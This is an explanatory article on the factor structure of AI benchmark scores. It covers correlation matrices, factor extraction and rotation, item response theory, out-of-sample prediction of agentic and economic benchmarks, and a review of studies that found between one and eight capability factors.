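# Low-dimensional factor structure of AI capabilities and the prediction of task performance

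## What a capability factor is and what it is asked to predict

A capability factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how AI models' scores on several benchmarks vary together. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and developers and outside testers now run dozens of them on each major model. Much of the resulting information is redundant, because a model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well on coding problems too. Researchers therefore try to summarize the scores with one number or a few, and to use those numbers to forecast results on tests nobody has run yet. People most want forecasts for agentic benchmarks, in which a model completes a task over many steps, usually with tools, and for economic benchmarks, which represent paid professional work.

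A capability factor is computed from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is a made-up example, with scores in percent.

| Model | Science questions | Coding problems | Long documents | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 75 | 40 |

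Scores mostly rise from the top of the table to the bottom, but the columns don't always rise together. Model C beats model B by 30 points at coding but loses to it by 15 as a customer-service agent. A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The correlations for the six pairs of columns range from 0.56 (coding and customer service) to 0.95 (science and long documents). All six are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

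Real matrices look much like this, but with more missing scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill 42% of the cells. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.82. The sample is small, and a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be counted. In another selection of benchmarks, the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro barely correlated (0.04). Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger dataset, with 421 configurations scored on 12 benchmarks from the public leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. A configuration is one base model run under one reasoning or effort setting. Every pair of these benchmarks also correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79.

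### From schoolchildren to AI models

Psychologists found this pattern in people first. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared children's school results with their performance on simple sensory tests, such as telling apart two nearly identical tones. At one preparatory school, he measured classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical talent. All fifteen pairs correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch discrimination with music to 0.83 for classics with French. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function".

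Later writers call this common element the general factor, or *g*. Nearly all tests load positively on it, where a loading is a coefficient that measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. These figures are very precise for the amount of data behind them, since the main correlation in the preparatory school came from 22 pupils. The general factor also did not account for everything the tests shared. When Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that language. Researchers using the method have since had to decide how many smaller factors belong beside the general one, and the studies of AI models that Zhu reviews give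 counts from one to eight.

Spearman also responded to the complaint that high marks in Greek syntax were no test of a man's capacity to command troops or administer provinces. He proposed measuring how accurately each examination reflects general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for the particular post, alongside specific abilities, instruction, honesty, zeal and so on. The research programme for AI models is the same, with benchmarks in place of examinations and agentic work in place of the post.

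Studying AI models instead of people changes the statistics. Children in a school are roughly independent draws from a population. Krakauer points out that AI models are successive products, each improving on its predecessors, and that companies train them on overlapping internet text and optimise them for known benchmarks. All of this can raise the correlations between scores even if no single ability underlies them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a cause, meaning a single capacity that explains why the scores agree. Prediction requires only the regularity, but the regularity must hold for models and tests outside the original table of scores. That is a demanding condition when the population of models changes every few months.

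### Why anyone wants a substitute

Agentic tests take time and money. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure at METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Staff choose and adjust the software that gives the model its tools. They launch six runs on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, restart the ones that break, and have several people check suspicious runs for cheating. Testing one model typically takes at least one to two weeks.

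Evaluation has also become more expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with a score of 65, taking an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The Intelligence Index is a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, in this case nine, into a single number. So a general index is no longer cheap either, and a substitute saves money only if its factors come from tests that cost less than the target.

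Cost probably explains some of the missing scores. Of Zhu's 421 configurations, only 103 had scores on all three of the sparsely covered economic benchmarks. If a few factors estimated from the other benchmarks could predict the missing scores, buyers and regulators would have estimates for hundreds of configurations that nobody has tested on economic tasks.

### The targets

Studies in this area repeatedly use the same few agentic and economic measures. Their scores are in different units, and none directly measures economic value.

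**GDPval** is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI's headline score is a model's win rate against the professional's own product, which depends heavily on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 wins 14% of the time on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint. Leaderboard studies mostly use a different score, from Artificial Analysis, which gives each model a command line and a web browser, runs the 220 public tasks (described in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*), and compares the models' products blind, in pairs. It converts the results to Elo ratings, as in chess, so a score has meaning only relative to other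 models.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, give or take 26, and models from Meta and Moonshot were about ten points behind. Under the usual Elo formula, its 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September, so older ratings can't be compared with these.

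**Terminal-Bench** tests models on command-line tasks in software engineering, system administration, security and similar fields. The score is the share of tasks whose result passes automatic checks. Scores depend heavily on the version of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1, according to R&D World (2026), and 42% on the harder version 4.0, according to TechSpot. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached 55.8% on version 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 had reached 60.9%. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a benchmark score can change by five points without any change in the model's capabilities. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 had the top score in November, 74.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

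**The τ-Bench (tau-bench) family** tests customer-service agents and scores them by the share of cases they resolve. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the agent and a simulated customer must both take actions to fix a technical fault. In τ³-Banking, the agent must search a large, disorganised store of bank documents and then make the right sequence of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 held the top score on the telecom test in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

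**The Remote Labor Index** comes closest to a market test. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid for, and an AI's score is the percentage of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a best score of 2.5%.

**METR's time horizon** converts success rates into human working time. METR times skilled people on its tasks, 228 in the current set and mostly software work, and fits a curve for each model:

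log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which is 2 to the power α/β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give 4 minutes for GPT-4; METR's figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes. These times measure how hard a task is for people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length: on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third and always fails on another third, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each task. In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision. METR considers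 estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Its plot ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos, so it does not include the models of late 2026.

Economic benchmarks sometimes rank the newest models differently. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis rates Fable 5.2 at 1830 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1733, a gap well outside the margins of error. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times. Different effort settings may explain part of the reversal, as may chance, since the AutomationBench lead is small. Still, any method that gives each model one number would have trouble predicting both results.

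### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between the claims that scores are correlated, that a few factors reproduce the score matrix, and that those factors predict scores not used to find them. The made-up table is enough to show how these claims differ.

The scores in the table are correlated, as they are in the large real matrices. How much a few factors can reproduce depends on the size of the correlations. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, this component captures a share (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. With 12 benchmarks, the share is only 36% when r = 0.3, even though every correlation is positive, and 81% when r = 0.79. Zhu finds a share of 79.4% in the real data, almost exactly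 what the mean correlation implies, so the share adds little information beyond that correlation.

The first three columns of the made-up table give a small example of reproduction. Replacing each model's three scores with their average gives 30, 40, 55, 70 and 80. Actual studies weight the columns, using methods explained in the next section. These five averages are a decent summary of the fifteen scores, since every score is within 10 points of its model's average. But the averages were calculated from the same scores they reproduce, so some of the fit was guaranteed.

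If nobody had run model B as a customer-service agent, we could predict its score by fitting the best straight line relating the average to the customer-service score for the other four models. The line predicts 16, but the true score is 35. The error of 19 points is nearly twice the worst error in the summary. Including B's own score in the fit raises the prediction to 22 and reduces the error to 13, because B's score then helps determine the line. Only the first prediction is an out-of-sample prediction, meaning a prediction of scores that were not used to fit the predicting model. Even that prediction required customer-service scores from four models. Factors can reduce the number of expensive runs, but someone still has to do enough of them to establish the link.

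The number of factors needed to reproduce the data can differ from the number that predicts best. Under the rule Zhu set in advance, one factor was enough for the leaderboard, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Yet with the linear methods that fitted best, several factors predicted held-out economic scores somewhat better than one did.

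## How factors are extracted from benchmark scores

To extract factors from a score matrix, researchers normally standardise the scores, correlate the benchmarks, fit a statistical model to the correlations, choose how many factors to keep, rotate the factors, and give each AI model a score on each one. Most of these steps are routine, but the number of factors and the rotation are judgement calls, so two careful analysts can find different abilities in the same scores.

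### Standardising and correlating

Because benchmarks use different units, analysts subtract each benchmark's mean from its scores and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Every benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1. In the made-up table, the science scores have a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of about 20, so model E's score of 80 becomes 1.2. Standardised scores, and any factors computed from them, only place a model relative to the others in the table.

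The correlations go into a square matrix, R, with a row and a column for each benchmark and ones on the diagonal. Factor analysis extracts the factors from R alone, without any information about what the benchmarks contain, so any link between a factor and a recognisable ability comes from the analyst's interpretation of the results.

### The common-factor model

For p benchmarks and k factors, the common-factor model is

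z = Λf + ε

Here z is the list of one AI model's p standardised scores, and f is the list of its k positions on the factors. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns. The last term, ε (epsilon), holds one leftover per benchmark: whatever only that benchmark tests, plus measurement error. The model assumes that the leftovers are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. The correlation matrix should then be

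Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is the correlation matrix that the model implies, and it is close to R when the model fits well. Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Ψ (psi) has the variance in each benchmark that the factors don't explain on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the factors alone must account for every correlation between two different benchmarks.

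Suppose three benchmarks load 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that the factor explains. The communalities are 81%, 64% and 49%, so the factor explains 65% of the total variance. The remaining 19%, 36% and 51% are the uniquenesses, which are the diagonal entries of Ψ.

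Real analyses estimate the loadings from R. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use principal axis factoring, which finds the Λ and Ψ that minimise the squared differences between R and the implied matrix. Zhu uses maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable, assuming they follow a normal distribution. In this example, one factor fits the three benchmarks exactly because three loadings have only three correlations to match. With twelve benchmarks, twelve loadings must match 66 correlations, so one factor can fail to fit them.

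### Factors and principal components

The first principal component of the same three benchmarks captures 76% of the total variance, 11 percentage points more than the factor, because it includes some of the variation specific to individual benchmarks. Its loadings are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, which are too high mainly for the last two benchmarks, the ones more weakly related to the factor. The product of their loadings implies a correlation of 0.73 between them, but their actual correlation is 0.56.

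*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes principal component analysis as a factor model with the error term set to zero. The method treats all variance as shared, including variance that arises because one benchmark requires an unusual answer format. This is fine for compressing a table of scores, but riskier for inferring an ability that should carry over to other tests.

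The choice between factor analysis and principal component analysis matters more for the smaller dimensions than for the largest. If twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, one factor explains 79% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 81%. Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with principal components of the same data using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. The coefficient ranged from 0.93 down to 0.29, and the match was limited beyond the strongest dimension.

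They also report that components predicted unseen tasks and AI models less accurately than factors did. Kearns found a lower average error with factors than with components on held-out tests (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily have arisen by chance, and the factor-based predictions also used each model's parameter count. The theoretical case for factors is stronger than the evidence that they predict better.

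### Choosing the number of factors

Most rules for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a principal component is the variance it captures, measured in units of one standardised benchmark's variance, so the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix R add up to the number of benchmarks. The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above one, because a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single benchmark. In the scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and keeps the components before the curve bends. A cumulative-variance rule adds factors until they explain a set share of the total variance, such as 85%.

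Parallel analysis decides how many factors to keep by comparing the eigenvalues with those of random data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a popular version, in which the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately. This destroys the correlations between benchmarks but leaves each benchmark with the same scores. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of first eigenvalues that chance can produce. If the real first eigenvalue is above, say, the 95th percentile of that range, the analyst keeps the first factor and moves on to the second.

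Information criteria compare how well whole models fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln L

where d is the number of estimated parameters, m the number of AI models in the table and L the likelihood of the fitted model. Lower is better. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln m with 2, a lighter penalty for any realistic sample.

These rules can disagree even in a small example. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other, as do two agentic benchmarks, and every mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.48 with every agentic one. This example has two factors by construction, which together explain 80% of the variance in each benchmark. The eigenvalues of R are 2.76, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20. The Kaiser rule keeps one factor, and so does the scree test if the analyst stops at the sharpest bend. The 85% rule keeps two, because one component explains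 only 69% of the total variance and two explain 90%. Parallel analysis keeps one no matter how many AI models are in the table, because the second eigenvalue of random data never settles below 1 and the second eigenvalue here is 0.84.

A variant of parallel analysis replaces the ones on the diagonal of R with the communalities, so that only shared variance counts. The eigenvalues become 2.56, 0.64, 0 and 0, while those from random data are near zero in large samples, so the second factor is kept. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this variant. The two versions also gave different results on real data in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). From a table of eight ability measures, the component version (with ones on the diagonal) kept two factors and the factor version (with communalities) kept three. One standard fit index also supported three factors, but no number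 of factors gave an acceptable fit on another.

High correlations make these disagreements worse. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a possible 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components together. The second eigenvalue needed to be 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, but it was 0.91. Dobriban and Owen call this problem shadowing. Shuffling the data turns the variance of a giant factor into noise, which raises the threshold for every later factor. They give overall ability in educational testing as a typical giant factor. Their remedy is to subtract the first factor before looking for the next, though *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that even the corrected method remains sensitive to very large signals.

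BIC instead selected four factors on Zhu's data. *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of surveys, explains the difference: eigenvalues measure how much variance a factor accounts for, whereas likelihoods measure how well the factor model fits the data. When one factor explains most of the variance, little noise remains, and even a small second factor can improve the fit noticeably. For twelve benchmarks and 96 AI models, a second factor adds 11 free parameters and a BIC penalty of about 50, so ln L has to rise by about 25 to offset it. The gain in ln L grows in proportion to the number of AI models, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so BIC selects smaller factors as more AI models are added.

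In simulations, where the true number of factors is known, parallel analysis outperforms the older rules, but only under certain conditions. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, generated data on 20 variables from three main factors. With 100 respondents, factors correlated at 0.5 and communalities of 0.6 to 0.8, parallel analysis found the right number about 98% of the time. The Kaiser rule was right 9% of the time, and its errors usually came from keeping too many factors. An automated scree test was right 2% of the time because it usually found only about one factor. When communalities were 0.2 to 0.4, parallel analysis was right only 11% of the time.

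Parallel analysis can undercount the factors on a leaderboard even though benchmark scores have high communalities, because a leaderboard has fewer tests per factor than this simulation and its factors may correlate more strongly. For example, if twelve benchmarks were split evenly among three factors that correlate at 0.7, and each factor explained 80% of the variance in its own four benchmarks, the second eigenvalue would be only about 1.2. That is below Zhu's threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis would probably report one factor instead of three. Finding one factor on a highly correlated leaderboard is therefore good evidence that there is no large second factor, but weak evidence that there is no second factor at all.

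The number of factors retained also tends to rise with the number of rows in the table. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) covers behavioural traits of modified language models. Parallel analysis retained three or four factors in its tables with 73 to 89 rows, but only one or two in those with 14 to 18. The smaller tables also left out whole types of modified model, so sample size may not be the only cause.

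Anyone who mainly wants predictions can choose the number of factors more directly. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) hide some known scores, try different numbers, and keep the one that recovers the hidden scores best.

### Rotation and the naming of factors

Even with the number settled, the loadings are not unique. The two mathematics and two agentic benchmarks have exactly the same correlations under all three of these solutions:

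| Solution | Mathematics benchmarks: factor 1, factor 2 | Agentic benchmarks: factor 1, factor 2 | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, −0.40 | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.85, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.85 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.89, 0 | 0, 0.89 | 0.60 |

An analyst would probably call the unrotated factors general ability and a leaning towards mathematics over agentic work. The orthogonal solution looks like two unrelated abilities that every benchmark requires to some extent. In the oblique solution, each benchmark requires one ability, but AI models that are good at mathematics tend to be good agents as well. No amount of data on these four benchmarks could distinguish between these descriptions, because all three fit identically.

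Rotation methods select among such solutions by favoring simple loadings. Varimax, the usual orthogonal method, makes each factor's loadings as uneven as possible, with a few large and the rest near zero, while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblimin, an oblique method, also favors simple loadings but lets the factors correlate. Zhu uses oblimin because an orthogonal rotation spreads a strong general factor across several supposedly independent ones. In the example, the first factor accounts for 80% of the common variance before rotation and 50% after orthogonal rotation. A claim that the first factor dominates therefore means little unless the rotation is stated.

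Even without rotation, the variance assigned to each factor depends on a convention for choosing the axes. On the axes that maximum likelihood produces, Zhu's three unrotated factors have 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance, so the first holds 74.5% of the total. Choosing the axes to maximize the first factor's variance would leave the other two with at most about 0.91 units each (the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix R) and give the first at least 83%.

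Naming the factors also requires judgement. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and an 85% threshold, and had two language models propose names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some names are well supported. Their factor for reading and summarising documents, for example, has eight tasks with loadings of 0.79 or more. "Social / Ethical Judgment" has much weaker support. Its two highest loadings are 0.38, on a test of comment toxicity, and 0.33, on the general knowledge test MMLU. The names also depend on the number of factors, since extracting six or seven instead of eight merged some of these skills and lost others.

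### Factor scores

The last step estimates where each AI model stands on each factor. The usual method, regression scoring, multiplies the standardised scores by a table of weights:

f̂ = Wᵀz, with W = R⁻¹ΛΦ

Multiplying by R⁻¹, the inverse of the correlation matrix, stops the score from counting overlapping benchmarks several times. The weights W minimise the expected squared error between the estimated and true positions. If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ drops out and W = R⁻¹Λ.

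For three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the factor score uses weights of 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17. The first benchmark counts most because it has the least variation that the others don't share. A principal component would weight them almost equally, at 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37. The factor score correlates at about 0.94 with the true position on the factor, so the ranking would contain some error even if the loadings were known perfectly.

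When benchmarks correlate very strongly, their correlation matrix R is hard to invert reliably, and small random variations in the data can change the weights a lot. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses ridge regularisation to shrink unstable weights. A factor's sign is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of all its loadings and scores doesn't change the fit. Zhu chooses each factor's sign so that the factor correlates positively with the average benchmark score.

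### Item response theory

Factor analysis treats a score as a straight-line function of ability, though no AI model can solve more than 100% of a test. Item response theory instead predicts the probability of success on a single question, or item. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(θ − b)

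θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%.

The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination a, which works much like a loading. An item with high discrimination sharply separates weak test-takers from strong ones. Kearns uses a three-parameter version, which adds a floor for guessing, such as 25% on four-option questions. He applies it to average scores on whole tests by assuming that all the questions in a test are equally hard. METR's time-horizon curve belongs to the same family, but it uses the logarithm of task length as the difficulty, and its slope varies by AI model rather than by item.

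With several abilities, the theory needs a rule for combining them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) sets out two. In a compensatory model the abilities add up before they enter the curve, so a strong skill makes up for a weak one. For two abilities this is

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where d is the item's difficulty. In a non-compensatory model each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances multiply:

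P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

On a task where all difficulties are 0 and all discriminations are 1, an agent with a coding ability of 2 and a planning ability of −2 has a 50% chance of success under the compensatory model and about 10% under the non-compensatory model. For an agent with 0 on both abilities, the chances are 50% and 25% respectively.

Ordinary factor analysis models each score as a sum of factors weighted by their loadings. This makes it compensatory, meaning that strength on one factor can offset weakness on another. Long agentic tasks plausibly don't work this way, at least when a single failed step ruins the result. If so, predictions from factors would overestimate how well AI models with one glaring weakness perform on these tasks.

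### Missing and bounded scores

R is computed from a matrix of benchmark scores, and most such matrices have missing entries. The simplest solution is to drop incomplete rows. Kearns lost only 181 of 4,576 AI models this way, because one leaderboard had run nearly all of them on the same tests. Zhu required scores on all twelve benchmarks, which reduced the sample from 421 configurations to 96. This limits the conclusions to AI models that someone chose to test on all twelve.

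Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 188 AI models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells in a table of models against benchmarks. Merging duplicates and requiring at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Requiring 16 scores per benchmark would have raised that share to 48% but left only 53 models and 53 benchmarks. They then estimated the empty cells by matrix completion. This method assigns a couple of numbers to each model and as many to each benchmark, then predicts a score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The algorithm fits the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

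Estimating factors from an incomplete table of scores uses far more of the data than discarding every model or benchmark with a gap, but the gaps are not random. Popular AI models are more likely to have scores on popular benchmarks, and many scores come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish. The estimates depend on the assumption that unpublished scores follow the same pattern as published ones.

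Scores also bunch up near 0% and 100%. On the physics benchmark CritPt, for example, most of the AI models in Zhu's data score close to zero and a few score far higher, so those few have a large influence on the correlations. The usual remedy is to stretch the ends of the scale with the logit transform, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.70. The transform also makes the compensatory model linear, so factor analysis of logits is a reasonable stand-in for item response theory. Elo ratings don't need the transform because they have no upper or lower limit.

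The transform can greatly change the first factor's share of common variance, in either direction. It cut the share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data but raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's. The two studies' shares are not strictly comparable, because Kearns's factors may correlate and Zhu computes the share before rotation. Still, anyone who reports how dominant the first factor is should report it on both scales.

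### Keeping held-out data out of the factors

A test of how well factors predict a benchmark is invalid if that benchmark's scores were used to compute the factors. In the three-benchmark example, a factor score computed from all three benchmarks explains 93% of the variance in the first, while one computed from only the other two explains 59%. The difference is entirely leakage, i.e. information from the held-out data that reaches the prediction, because the first benchmark makes up most of the three-benchmark score.

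Even with the target benchmark's column removed, an AI model in the test set can affect the factors used to predict its own score, because the means, standard deviations, loadings and weights are all computed from the table's rows. Zhu therefore drops the target benchmark and also splits the AI models into five groups, setting aside each group in turn. Zhu computes the standardisation, the factor model and the weights W from the other four groups, then applies them unchanged to the fifth and predicts its scores on the target. Zhu chooses the predicting model's settings using a further split within the four training groups.

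Information from the test set can also leak into the choice of how many factors to use, if an analyst tries several numbers and reports the one that did best on the test set. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses the training data to settle on three factors for its main results, although other numbers sometimes predicted better.

Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. If one configuration of a base model is in the training data and another is in the test set, the prediction is close to copying. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one configuration per AI model for this reason. They also predict each of 27 AI models from a table of scores that predates its release. A random split would use later models' scores to predict earlier ones, and a forecaster would not have those scores.

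## How many factors studies of benchmark scores have found

Factor studies of AI benchmark scores have kept anywhere from one to eight factors. Their results are more similar than those counts suggest, because in most of the datasets one factor explains half the variance or more. The studies differ on the smaller factors. For forecasting agentic or paid work, the important question is whether agentic ability is one of these smaller factors.

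### Early results: three factors, then two

According to Kearns, factor analysis of language models began with *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023). They analysed the scores of 29 models, including GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which stops adding factors when the gain in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most variance, 33%, and the three together explained 82%.

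The three-factor model fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of only 0.70. A perfect fit scores 1, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit because they had so few language models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

Both analyses use the same 29 models, though, and two of these, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. They score 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scores above 1.1, so the factor mainly separates these two models from the rest.

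Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, whereas tests of human ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Looser filters, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

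Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors below a general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted badly, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 respectively on another fit index that should reach 0.95.

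They finally accepted a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with the general one. The general factor explains 65.6% of the variance. The narrower factor covers the reading and knowledge tests, with an average loading of 0.50. To make the model fit, they had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the two factors explain, and they chose those pairs after looking at the data. The general factor is well supported, but the count of two factors partly results from this search for a model that fit.

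The tests also covered a narrow range. Nine of the twelve came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the three composite tests of subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more with one another. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor's share.

### Eight factors and one factor

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The tasks include sentiment classification, detecting whether one sentence implies another, summarising news, and answering medical and legal questions. To check the factors' stability, they removed a random 30% of the models, five times. All eight factors reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. Removing any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. Extracting nine or ten factors produced redundant ones.

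These checks show that the eight factors don't depend on a few models or tasks. They are weaker evidence that all eight matter, because neither the Kaiser rule nor the 85% threshold used to choose that number compares the factors with chance. On random scores for 60 models and 44 tasks, the Kaiser rule alone would keep more than a dozen factors. Maimon and colleagues present eight as a compromise between statistical support, stability and ease of interpretation, rather than as the one correct number.

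Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. They used the same extraction method, principal axis factoring, and chose the number of factors by parallel analysis. The factor explains 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loads heavily on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test. Zhu also kept one factor under parallel analysis, using twelve benchmarks from the same company.

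### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer tracks the general factor over time. Only 19 of the 39 models in that dataset had scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the coding test HumanEval). The first principal component explains 90% of the variance among those 19. Part of that share is due to progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, and parallel analysis still indicated one component.

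The claim that the general factor rose and then fell comes from splitting the models by release date. That analysis excludes GPQA Diamond, which leaves four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

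Krakauer links the last drop to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, but acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor. Four models are too few to confirm much else either. Even if their scores on four benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance, because only three components can share it. The second eigenvalue listed for this period, 1.88, is also too large on the usual scale, where the eigenvalues add up to 4. A 64% share makes the first one 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the rest.

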